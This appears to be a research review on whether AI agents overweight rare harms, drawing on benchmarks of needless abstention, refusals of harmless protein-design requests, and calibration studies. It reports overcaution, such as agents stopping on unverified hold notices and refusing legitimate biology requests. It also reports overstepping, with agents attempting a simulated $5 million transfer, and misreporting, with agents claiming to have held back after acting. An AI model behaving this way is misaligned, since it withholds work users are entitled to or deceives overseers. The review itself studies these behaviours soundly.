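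Xiao took 51 tasks that an agent should finish and added an unverified notice that the item was on hold. Nothing else about the tasks changed, so the right response was still to finish, after checking if necessary. Xiao counted a needless abstention when an agent completed the original task but not the version with the notice. Each agent did the tasks once with its usual instructions and once with an added prompt to put caution first.

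| Model | Needless abstention, usual prompt | Needless abstention, cautious prompt | Original tasks completed, usual / cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% / 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% / 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% / 71% |

The jump from 9.8% to 86.3% is weak evidence of how Gemini weighs a rare harm, because the cautious prompt told the agent to stop and report to the user if it found any warning, hold or restriction. An agent that stopped was mostly following that instruction. The rates under the usual prompt are better evidence of the agents' own judgement, but they don't establish overweighting either. An agent that gave the notice a 5% chance of being true would be right to stop if the harm from ignoring a real hold were at least 19 times the benefit of finishing. It might also have thought that asking the user was worth the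 delay.

Without a false notice, the agents given the usual prompt completed 88% to 98% of the same tasks. They therefore abstained needlessly on at most 2% to 12%, and some of those failures may have been ordinary mistakes.

Xiao also varied the wording of a real reason to stop, so stopping was the right response in both cases. Some agents read an explicit warning that a document was under a litigation hold and that nobody should process or distribute it. Others read a plain record that the document was an exhibit in a lawsuit and that legal staff had added it to the hold set.

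DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped in 100% of cases when given the warning and in none when given the plain facts. GPT-5.4 stopped in 95% of cases with the warning and 48% with the plain facts, and Gemini 3 Flash in 43% and 14%. An agent that worked out the same probability and size of loss from both texts would have stopped equally often with each.

There were only seven cases, and only DeepSeek's difference was statistically significant. In a second set of seven tasks, about publishing documents, DeepSeek's difference disappeared. GPT-5.4 still stopped more often after the warning, by 43 percentage points, while Gemini stopped less often, by 14 points, but none of the three models showed a significant difference. The texts also differed in more than tone, since only the warning explicitly forbade the action. An agent might have understood the facts without realising that they ruled out what it was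 about to do.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The most familiar complaint about over-caution is that models refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic test suites for this behaviour are close to saturated across six models, which leaves little for them to measure.

The results differ for specialised requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. Each group of three requests posed the same kind of task for different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. The models' refusal rates for requests about ordinary human proteins ranged from 0% to 91.5%.

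| Model | Refused, human proteins | Refused, toxins and controlled organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or less of the harmless requests. Most of the refusals came from the other six, four of them made by Anthropic. If language models in general overweighted remote harms, the refusals should be spread across more models. But a low refusal rate doesn't prove good judgement, because Mistral Large 3 helped with nearly everything, including 74 of 75 attempts at requests that the researchers had written to be plainly harmful.

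Given this threshold, even a 90% refusal rate doesn't demonstrate an inflated weight. If a request has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a biological weapon, refusing it makes sense when the harm is about a million times the benefit. A developer might reasonably think the harm is that large for a weapon that could kill thousands.

Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless requests, while Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Both versions refused every request in the most dangerous group. Of the 23 requests that only Opus 4.7 refused, 21 were harmless and two concerned pathogens, so on this set of requests the extra caution mostly blocked legitimate help.

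It is unclear how much of this caution comes from the model itself. Weidener and colleagues tested the service that customers use, including any filters around the model. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% cited safety policy, and the researchers think a filter with a few standard replies is a likely explanation. A filter that blocks a topic doesn't weigh the chance of harm against the benefit. Even when the model itself refuses, training may have taught it to avoid the topic without changing how it weighs risks in general.

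### Too little caution

Agents with tools also make the opposite mistake of continuing when they should stop, and in the broadest comparison they made it more often. Liu and colleagues ran 17 models on all 263 pairs of tasks in their benchmark. On average, the agents succeeded in 80.6% of the tasks they should have finished and 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping (79.0%) than at finishing (76.5%). At the other extreme, Gemini 3 Flash scored 43.6% for stopping and 91.7% for finishing.

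The lower score for stopping overstates how often the agent acted when it should have stopped, because it also counts the 17.8% of those runs in which the agent withheld the action but didn't tell the user it was declining. The agent went ahead without objection in 19.7% of the runs, and in another 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have held back. Agents needlessly refused at most 19.4% of the tasks they should have finished, and probably far fewer, since that figure includes every other kind of failure.

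An agent that gave harm too much weight should be more reluctant to change something than to report information. But on tasks with a reason to stop, the agents declined about as often when asked to send, delete or pay for something (63.0%) as when asked only to report information (62.0%). Three of them tried to transfer $5 million in a simulated bank and failed only because the account held too little money. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, the agents had already seen it in 74% of the cases where they failed to stop.

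Each of these tasks contains a definite reason to stop, so they don't measure how an agent treats a 1% chance of harm. But the results are evidence against a general reluctance to act, since the agents went ahead in more than a fifth of the runs where they should have stopped.

### How far the claim is established

The evidence doesn't establish that agents overweight rare harms. None of these experiments gave an agent both a small, known chance of harm and a cost large enough to test the threshold. The answer-or-defer experiment came closest because it fixed the costs, and its models mostly erred towards taking the risk.

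There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that some deployed services refuse many harmless biology requests and some agents stop when they encounter an unverified warning. Either behavior could come from an overestimate of the danger, a very heavy weight on avoiding harm, or a learned response to certain words and topics. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to ask the agent for its estimate of the risk before it decides, then compare that estimate with how often the harm occurs.

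## Testing whether models overestimate the chance of harm

An agent that refuses to clear old files may weigh the danger correctly and simply be wrong about how large it is. According to this explanation, the agent counts gains and losses at face value and gives each outcome a decision weight equal to its estimated probability, but the estimate is too high. Let p now stand for the true chance of harm and q for the agent's estimate of it. The earlier threshold for acting then becomes

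q < B / (B + C)

where B is again the benefit and C the cost of the harm. In the file example, with $5 to save and $200 to lose, the limit is 5/205, or 2.4%.

### Comparing the estimate with the true rate and the choice

To test this explanation, an experimenter asks the agent to estimate the chance of harm (q), measures the actual chance (p), and checks whether q explains what the agent did. Measuring p takes some care because declined actions have no outcomes to count. The experimenter can run those actions on a copy of the server, or build a simulated server where users still need exactly 1% of the files.

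The choice is easier to check in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability, logit(q), is ln(q / (1 − q)), which is 0 at 50% and about −4.6 at 1%. An agent that follows expected value refuses when logit(q) + ln(C/B) is above zero. One more term, d, can represent any caution that the estimate leaves unexplained:

refuse when logit(q) + ln(C/B) + d > 0

The experimenter estimates d by varying the possible losses and gains over many tasks. For an agent that maximizes expected value using its own estimates, d is 0. For one that weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, d is ln(2.25), or 0.81. Poor calibration is the whole explanation only if the agent's estimate q is above the true chance p and d is close to 0. Suppose the agent in the file example estimates a 2% chance of harm and still refuses. Its estimate is double the true risk but still below the 2.4% limit, so something other than the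 overestimate must have caused the refusal.

The experimenter can also try to replace the agent's estimate by telling it that users later needed 1% of such files, then offer the same choice again. If an inflated estimate caused the refusals, most of them should disappear. If the refusals persist, either something else is causing them or the agent is still using its own estimate.

### Why overconfidence makes small risks look smaller

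Estimates can be wrong in two ways, and a straight line in log-odds gives each its own number:

logit(q) = a + b × logit(p)

The slope b controls how extreme the estimates are. A slope below 1 pulls them towards 50%, so the model overestimates the chance of rare events and underestimates the chance of near-certain ones. A slope above 1 pushes them towards 0% and 100%, which is ordinary overconfidence. The shift a moves every estimate in the same direction by multiplying its odds by e^a.

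| Shift a | Slope b | Estimate when the truth is 1% | When it is 10% | When it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (calibrated) | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.25% | 5.4% | 50% |
| 1.39 | 1 | 3.9% | 30.8% | 80% |
| 1.39 | 1.3 | 1.0% | 18.7% | 80% |

An overconfident agent with a slope of 1.3 and no shift estimates a 1% chance of harm as 0.25%, so it should be reckless about rare harms. In the last row, a shift that multiplies the odds of harm by four only brings the estimate back to the correct 1%. Evidence that a model is overconfident therefore counts against the calibration explanation, unless the model's estimates are also shifted strongly towards harm.

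A slope of 0.7 and a shift of 1.39 give the same estimate at 1%, so the experimenter needs events at several true rates to tell them apart. The questions should also include rare benefits and reversed wordings, such as asking for the chance that nobody will need the file. Otherwise, a tendency to overestimate whatever event the question names could be mistaken for a specific tendency to overestimate harm.

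Random error can look like a bias too. Suppose half of an agent's estimates triple the true odds and the other half divide them by three. For a 1% risk, it will answer 2.9% half the time and 0.34% the other half. The average is 1.6%, well above the truth, even though a is 0 and b is 1. An experimenter who reports only average estimates could mistake this noise for a tendency to overestimate risk.

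### Calibration before and after RLHF

Most research on calibration has measured how confident models are in their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard account, which goes back to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RLHF make their calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reaches the same view from several later studies. It adds that the confidence models trained as assistants state in words can match their accuracy better than the probabilities they assign to the text of their answers.

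Newer experiments only partly support the account. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO, then measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.034 after SFT and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, and DPO gave a result similar to reinforcement learning. But the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and the further round slightly reduced its error by raising its accuracy towards its confidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that SFT can repair calibration than that reinforcement learning damages it.

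RLVR seems to increase overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that every model had a calibration error above 0.3 on mathematical problems before RLVR, and that RLVR made the models more confident and their calibration worse. Results on medical questions are more varied. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but came fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated, and larger models in the GPT-5 series did better than smaller ones.

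Most of these errors would make a model underestimate harm, so they don't explain excessive caution. Suppose an action does harm whenever the model has misjudged the situation. A model that is 95% confident but right only 85% of the time puts the chance of harm at 5% when it is really 15%. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models answered far too many questions despite heavy penalties for mistakes. RLHF could make a model overestimate rare harms only by adding a separate bias towards predicting harm, which measuring confidence in quiz answers can't detect.

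*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) plotted calibration curves for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 31 datasets. The curves often lay entirely on one side of the line of perfect calibration, so the estimates were too high or too low across the whole range. Because the errors went in both directions, the result doesn't point to a general tendency to overestimate the chance of bad outcomes.

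Current models also differ in the direction of their error. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents designed experiments and forecast events that they had registered in advance. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 overestimated how often the events would occur, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated it. The events were not necessarily harmful. They were not rare either, since a forecast from base rates alone had a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.240, close to the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

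### Too few rare events to count

Evidence accumulates slowly when the true rate of harm is only 1%. Suppose a model gives each of 300 events a 3% chance. About nine will happen if the model is right, and about three if the true rate is 1%. If the true rate were 3%, three or fewer would happen only about 2% of the time, so 300 cases are just about enough to detect a threefold overestimate.

Few collections of questions contain that many rare events. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, has a benchmark of 2,015 yes-or-no questions. If a tenth of them deserved a forecast of 1%, about two of those events would happen, but two would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 0.5% or 2%. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) had the same problem with 178 resolved prediction markets. In the 160 markets priced at 55% or less, the prices implied that 60 events would happen, and 50 did. The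 paper concluded that the data were consistent with a known tendency to overprice unlikely events but too few to establish it.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted a version of the log-odds line to 429,000 prediction-market contracts. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so this kind of fit runs in the other direction, predicting the outcome from the price. A slope above 1 in Le's fit therefore corresponds to a b below 1 in the line used here. Le found that prices in political markets were compressed towards 50% in this way. Even with so many contracts, roughly half the raw variation in slopes was estimation noise under conservative assumptions.

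Errors in small probabilities also barely change the usual scores. A model that gives a 1% event a 4% chance adds only 0.0009 to its expected Brier score, the square of its 0.03 error. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026) that their 1,417 questions can detect differences of 0.004. An agent could therefore overstate every 1% risk fourfold without any visible effect on its ranking. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring rules for very small probabilities. The paper applies them to the chance that a model produces a particular output, but the same idea would suit estimates of harm.

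Experiments in which the true rates are known have a similar problem of scale. In *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), panels of simulated experts estimated how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The panels, run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, and their estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average. That is impressive for success rates spread from 0 to 100%, but an overestimate of 4 points would turn a 1% risk into 5%.

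*Scalable Delphi* also reports a comparison in which the models' estimates of ransomware risk differed systematically from those of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz traced the gap to an ambiguity about what the question assumed, and clearer wording produced consistent answers. An ambiguous question may therefore make a model seem to exaggerate a risk when it has estimated a different one.

### Rounding sets a floor

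Models that give probabilities as percentages seldom use all the numbers available. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), earlier research found that most stated confidences were multiples of 5. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), two models judging translations used only multiples of 10%. A model that gives no figure between zero and 5% must report a 1% risk as one or the other. If it reported 5%, it would refuse to clear the files because of rounding alone.

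*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that ordinary stated confidences took at most 12 different values on any dataset. Averaging over the probabilities that the model gave to each possible digit produced finer-grained estimates, with at least 630 values. For risks below 1%, it is simpler to ask the model how many cases in 10,000 would end in harm, or to have it choose between a bet on the event and a draw from a box with known odds.

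Expressions such as "unlikely" are no substitute for numerical probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities to these expressions than people do, so a user who calls a failure "unlikely" may give the model a more alarming estimate than intended. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested the reverse, with nine models choosing a phrase to describe a known probability. The lowest probability tested was 5%. The calibration measure also considered only whether stronger phrases went with higher probabilities, so a model whose phrases were all too alarming could still score well.

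### Estimates of disease risk

Some of the few direct comparisons between models' estimates and very low known rates come from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 five cases that 553 clinicians had already assessed. They ran each prompt 100 times and compared the estimates with reference probabilities from research.

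| Case | Reference | GPT-4, median | Clinicians, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, before a test | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| Breast cancer, after a negative test | Under 0.05% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Cardiac ischemia, before a test | 1–4% | 3% | 10% |
| Cardiac ischemia, after a negative test | 0.4–3% | 5% | 5% |
| Cardiac ischemia, after a positive test | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary infection, before a test | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |
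| Hypothetical disease, after a positive test | 2% | 2% | 95% |

GPT-4 overestimated several small risks, as it should if the calibration explanation is right, though usually by less than the clinicians did. Its errors varied too much for a single shift in the odds to explain them. Its odds were about four times too high for breast cancer before the test, within the reference range for ischemia, and at least 35 times too high for urinary infection. The patient in the infection case had bacteria but no symptoms, but the question called the problem a urinary tract infection, and the model probably accepted that description. GPT-4 was almost exactly right about the hypothetical disease, where it only had to calculate from numbers in the prompt.

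GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer studies differ on the direction of the error. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model's predictions of a dangerous complication of bleeding in the brain with those of intensive-care specialists. The model's probabilities were slightly too high in the later phases of the illness. It also rated patients "low" risk much less often than the specialists did, including patients who never developed the complication. The small overestimate is unlikely to explain such a large difference in labels. Part of the model's caution probably comes from where it sets the cutoff for "low" rather than from the probabilities it estimates.

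Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with a standard score for the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, using all 384 combinations of findings that the score allows. When the model disagreed with the score, it nearly always chose a lower category of risk. It called 24.2% of the high-risk profiles low risk when the prompt listed every finding as present or absent, compared with 1.4% when the prompt listed only the findings that were present. The score is a clinical rule and not a record of outcomes, so the result doesn't prove that the model underestimated the danger, but it is hard to reconcile with a general habit of exaggerating it.

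A model's estimates may rise with the right risk factors and still be wrong about how large the risk is. In *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models*, Cristofor, Onicescu and colleagues (2026) changed one detail at a time in the description of a low-risk pregnancy and measured each change's effect on eight models' estimates, in log-odds. Claude Opus 4.5's effects had a correlation of 0.78 with those in a validated clinical model, compared with 0.39 for Grok 4. Even a model whose effects matched the clinical model's perfectly could overestimate every patient's risk, because adding the same amount to all of its log-odds would leave the effects unchanged.

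### Picturing the extreme version

FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes how forecasting agents sometimes imagine an event in its most dramatic form, which can lead them to underestimate its probability rather than overestimate it. In October 2025, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to forecast whether the United States would carry out a confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela by the end of the year. It gave a probability of 15%, citing air defences, opposition in Congress and the shortage of troops for an invasion. Most of those obstacles applied only to a large attack. In December, the CIA hit an empty dock with a drone, which was enough for the answer to be yes.

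The same agent gave a 7% chance that international inspectors would visit any Iranian nuclear site other than Bushehr. It focused on access to bombed enrichment plants, although inspections at undamaged sites also counted and were already under way. It gave a 3% chance that direct talks between Israel and Lebanon would be announced, because it was considering formal peace negotiations. A meeting that included civilian representatives of both governments turned out to qualify. In each case, the agent correctly judged the extreme version unlikely, but then applied that low probability to every outcome that would have counted.

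These cases can't establish an average bias, because the researchers deliberately looked for failures. Liptay and colleagues examined 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, judged either by outcome or against a more accurate forecaster, and human experts found serious reasoning errors in 24. Some errors went the other way. The agent put the chance of a prolonged strike at Nigerian universities at 72%, largely because it took a union leader's threats literally. The more accurate forecaster gave it 30%, and no prolonged strike occurred.

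Considering the worst case could still make an agent too cautious, if it led the agent to overestimate the cost of the harm rather than its probability. Suppose an agent about to delete old files considers the loss of the whole archive. It might estimate a 0.1% chance of losing $10,000, when the realistic risk is a 1% chance of losing $200. Its expected loss would be $10 instead of $2, so it would refuse to delete the files to save $5, even though its probability was ten times too low. An experimenter who asked only for the probability would conclude that the agent underestimated the danger, and couldn't explain why it refused. The experimenter also needs to ask the agent what harm it has in mind and how much that harm would cost.

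### Inflated upper tails

More capable models overestimate some extreme outcomes. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) showed models the rising part of a series of numbers and asked for a range of forecasts, including a 90th percentile, the value that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. Some series came from simulated epidemics, where the number of cases grew exponentially until an intervention reversed the trend. More capable models forecast these series less accurately, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. They were more accurate on series that grew in a straight line and could also crash, where the correlation was +0.61.

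The errors were concentrated in the upper tail. Capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow the exponential growth but hardly changed their 10th percentile. The same pattern appeared in real records of COVID-19, hyperinflation and house prices, and in 1,339 seasonal measles outbreaks in the United States, but not in influenza data, where growth is less explosive.

A forecast like this overstates the chance of a disaster in an epidemic and the chance of a large gain in house prices just before a crash. Merrill and colleagues found the error in both cases, so the forecasts were biased towards continued growth, not towards harm in particular. Their result supports the calibration explanation only where harm grows exponentially, and it concerns a 10% tail, not a 1% risk.

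Post-training contributed to the overestimates. One study compared base and assistant versions of Llama-3.1 at two sizes, on simulated epidemics that later declined. The assistant version's error was at least ten times the base model's on 41% of the series at 70 billion parameters and on 63% at 405 billion. Few other measurements show post-training raising a model's estimates rather than only making it more confident in its answers. The comparison covers everything after base training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

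Information about a possible reversal didn't reliably improve the models' forecasts. When the prompt named the country and start date of a COVID-19 outbreak, more capable models did better again, but similar information made no difference for hyperinflation. One Claude Opus 4.6 forecast for Brazil mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but still followed the trend. The model's median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

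### When the estimate does not explain the choice

A model can estimate a probability correctly and still make a poor decision. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of a gain and a bad one a 25% chance, and the models had to infer the stock's type from past results. If g is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10g − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when g is above 80%.

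Before each choice, the models described what an unrelated image brought to mind. They chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after a positive image than after a negative one. The image hardly changed their stated probability that the stock was good, which stayed close to the mathematically correct value. Even at the same stated probability, they chose the stock more often after a positive image, and they would have earned more by acting on their own estimates. In the terms used above, the images changed d but had little effect on q.

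The timing of the questions makes this conclusion less secure. The models chose soon after seeing the image but estimated the probability at the end of the round, once they knew the payoff. When Zheng asked for the probability directly after the image, the images influenced the estimates too. Some of the apparent gap between belief and choice may therefore exist because the models gave them at different times. An experimenter can avoid this by asking for the estimate and the choice in separate conversations, at the same point and with the same information.

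The chances of loss in Zheng's experiment were also large, since even the good stock lost money a quarter of the time, and the GPT-5 models showed a smaller gap than the older ones. The experiment proves that a model can make an accurate estimate and still choose poorly, but not that current models do this when the chance of loss is 1%.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a similar division across model generations. They gave models from four families classic psychological questions about beliefs, such as judging a probability, and about preferences, such as choosing between gambles. More advanced models reasoned better about beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. But on the six preference questions, more advanced models gave more of the irrational answers typical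 of people. Claude 2 gave one such answer, Claude 3 Haiku three, and Claude 3 Opus four.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested later mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected value. If the earlier trend had continued, better calibration would do little to reduce excessive caution. The six questions also covered several departures from rational choice, not all of which involve small probabilities. In one pair, people change their answer when the same final payoffs, at even odds, are presented as losses instead of gains.

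Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF made the models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improved their beliefs. They compared finished commercial models that differed in size, data and training all at once, so the comparison can't show which stage of training caused either change.

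## Testing where in training the effect arises

Checkpoints of a single model are better evidence of where in training it became cautious than the finished commercial models that Bini and colleagues compared. If the model would pay $1 before preference training and $3 afterwards to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100, something in that stage raised the premium. Each stage of training could raise the premium in a different way and leave different traces.

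### Three routes to excessive caution

A base model that accurately predicts the decisions people write about will also reproduce their distortions, such as giving a 1% chance of loss the weight of 4%. Pretraining would mainly change the decision weight this way, though the text could also pass on people's loss aversion. It should also make the model overweight unlikely gains, since people buy lottery tickets as well as insurance. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* offers preliminary evidence that one bias in choice can appear without fine-tuning or human feedback. The bias favours options that did well relative to their alternatives, sometimes over options with higher payoffs. This makes the pretraining route more plausible, although the bias doesn't involve rare losses.

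Preference training could instead raise the cost that a model sets on harm. Suppose raters count every harm in full but notice only a fraction v of the benefit that needless refusals throw away. A model that learned from their judgements would act only if

(1 − p)vB > pC

With v at 10%, an agent that correctly puts the chance of harm at 1% would refuse once the harm was 9.9 times as large as the benefit, instead of 99 times. The raters' oversight has the same effect as making every harm ten times as large. The agent would therefore also refuse a bet at even odds unless the possible gain was more than ten times the possible loss. Marks and Vollberg found little loss aversion at even odds, so this reluctance had not spread to small bets. It could still exist in the tasks that raters usually judge, such as requests for medical advice.

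A developer's written guidance on weighing unlikely harms against unhelpfulness can show only what raters were supposed to reward. The reward model used in RLHF, which developers fit to the raters' judgements, is better evidence of what they did reward. An experimenter can vary the price in the $100 gamble and have the reward model score two equally long answers, one for paying and one for declining. The price at which the scores are equal is the premium implied by the raters' judgements, before the language model has learned from them.

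Training examples could distort the estimated probability. Developers have good reason to include many cases of harm, because a random sample of ordinary requests would contain too few to learn from. Suppose harm occurs in 0.1% of real cases but 20% of examples. The odds of harm are then 0.20/0.80 in the examples and 0.001/0.999 in the world, which differ by a factor of about 250. If the model learns the rate in the examples and otherwise interprets the evidence correctly, Bayes' rule gives its estimate q as

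q / (1 − q) = 250 × p / (1 − p)

A true risk of 0.01% would become about 2.4%, and a true risk of 1% would become 72%. In the file example, the agent should refuse above 2.4%, so it would be close to refusing a deletion that does harm once in ten thousand times.

An error that large should be easy to notice. GPT-4's odds for breast cancer before a test were only about four times too high, which this route would produce if harm made up 0.4% of the examples instead of 0.1%. A model also learns how often things go wrong from a large amount of other text, so it may never treat the rate in the examples as the real rate. Examples of harm might also just teach it to refuse similar requests, without changing any estimate.

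| Route | Part of the decision it changes | Checkpoint where it should appear | Effect when the prompt states the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text carries human attitudes | Decision weight, perhaps also loss aversion | Base model | Persists, and affects unlikely gains too |
| Raters overlook needless refusals | Cost set on harm | After preference training | Persists at every probability of loss |
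| Examples contain too much harm | Estimated probability | Usually after SFT | Disappears if the model uses the stated odds |

### Comparing checkpoints fairly

An experimenter can compare checkpoints by giving each one the same gambles, in the same wordings and orders, and looking for the stage at which the answers change. This takes more data than measuring one model, because the rates measured at both checkpoints are uncertain. With ten answers to a question from each checkpoint and rates near 50%, the difference between the two rates has a 95% margin of error of about 44 percentage points. With 256 answers from each, the margin is about 9 points.

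The base model is the hardest checkpoint to test because it may continue a question about a gamble with another question, a list of exam answers or a forum argument about insurance. One remedy is to include a few worked examples in the prompt, so that the most natural continuation is an answer in the same form. The examples should not favor caution or risk-taking. A choice between a certain loss of $2 and a certain loss of $5, for instance, shows the format without involving risk. The correct answers should be split evenly between A and B, and the same examples should be used for every later checkpoint so that the prompt doesn't change along with the training.

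The other remedy is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, instead of having it write one. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.20% to "A", which means paying the $3, and 0.05% to "B", which means keeping the gamble. The rest goes to other words. Paying then gets 80% of the probability on valid answers. When the experimenter swaps the options, the model assigns 0.14% to "A", now the gamble, and 0.06% to "B", so paying gets only 30%. Averaging the two results in log-odds (1.39 and −0.85) gives 0.27, or 57% for paying, so most of the preference for paying in the first result was a preference for the letter A.

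Such effects are common enough to spoil a comparison. Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. In the example above, the two valid answers also get only about 0.25% of the probability between them, so the model's preference for one over the other may mean little. Worked examples should raise that share, so the two remedies work best together.

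An experimenter can also test each model in the format that suits its training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) gave base models plain text to complete and assistant models chat prompts. The assistant models predicted people's choices between lotteries better than their base versions did, winning 2.2 comparisons for each one they lost. In games with several rounds, the base models predicted better, by 9.7 wins to 1. If pretraining gave models human attitudes to risk and later stages removed them, one would expect the base models to predict better on lotteries too.

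That result is only weak evidence against the pretraining route. People often choose the option with the higher expected value, so a model that calculates well will predict many of their choices without sharing their distortions. A base model could have those distortions and still predict badly because it answers erratically. The format also changes along with the training, so testing the assistant models in both formats would help to separate the two effects. If a model were cautious in a chat but not when completing a document, its training would have tied the caution to the role of assistant.

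Reading off answer probabilities forces reasoning models to answer before they have worked through the numbers. This immediate answer is the fairest comparison with a base model, but users see the answer that follows the reasoning, so an experimenter needs to measure both.

### Reasoning and conversational versions of one model

Ge and colleagues used their three pairs of gambles to compare reasoning and conversational versions of three open models. The versions differed most clearly in decisiveness, which the fit restricted to values between 0.01 (almost random choice) and 1,000.

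| Model | Version | Decisiveness on gains | Decisiveness on losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Conversational | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematical reasoning | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | Conversational | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B | Reasoning | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Conversational | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In every pair, the reasoning version chose much more consistently. When the odds were stated, the open reasoning models, including a larger Olmo-3, made choices that correlated at 0.98 or more with one another's and strongly with those of an agent that follows expected value.

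These are all finished models. To find which stage causes the effect, the researchers also tested Olmo-3 checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, the final stage. The table gives decisiveness on losses after each stage, with stated odds and with lists of past outcomes.

| Olmo-3 model | Stated odds (SFT, DPO, RLVR) | Past outcomes (SFT, DPO, RLVR) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, conversational | 130, 142, 121 | 0.01, 0.07, 1.29 |
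| 7B, reasoning | 509, 1,000, 1,000 | 10.6, 824, 466 |
| 32B, reasoning | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 355, 563, 235 |

Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of DPO or RLVR. Decisiveness on losses rose after DPO wherever it wasn't already at the limit, but each value also depends on the γ and σ fitted with it. In the largest increase, from 10.6 to 824, the starting value is doubtful because the fitted curve typically missed the pre-DPO checkpoint's choice rates by about 31 percentage points.

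No training stage clearly created or removed an overweighting of small chances. With stated odds, γ stayed at 0.80 or 0.81 in the conversational model and between 1.13 and 1.16 in the reasoning models. But the three pairs of gambles barely constrain γ, and the interval for the 7B reasoning model after SFT runs from 0.85 to 1.58. A stage could therefore have changed how these models weight a 1% chance of loss without the results showing it.

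The two 7B models come from the same base model and already differ after SFT, so Ge and colleagues suggest SFT as the main source of the difference. Olmo's developers started the conversational model's SFT from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint. That checkpoint already chose consistently, but its decisiveness on losses fell from 509 to 130 after further SFT on different examples. SFT may therefore have made the reasoning model more consistent and the conversational model less so.

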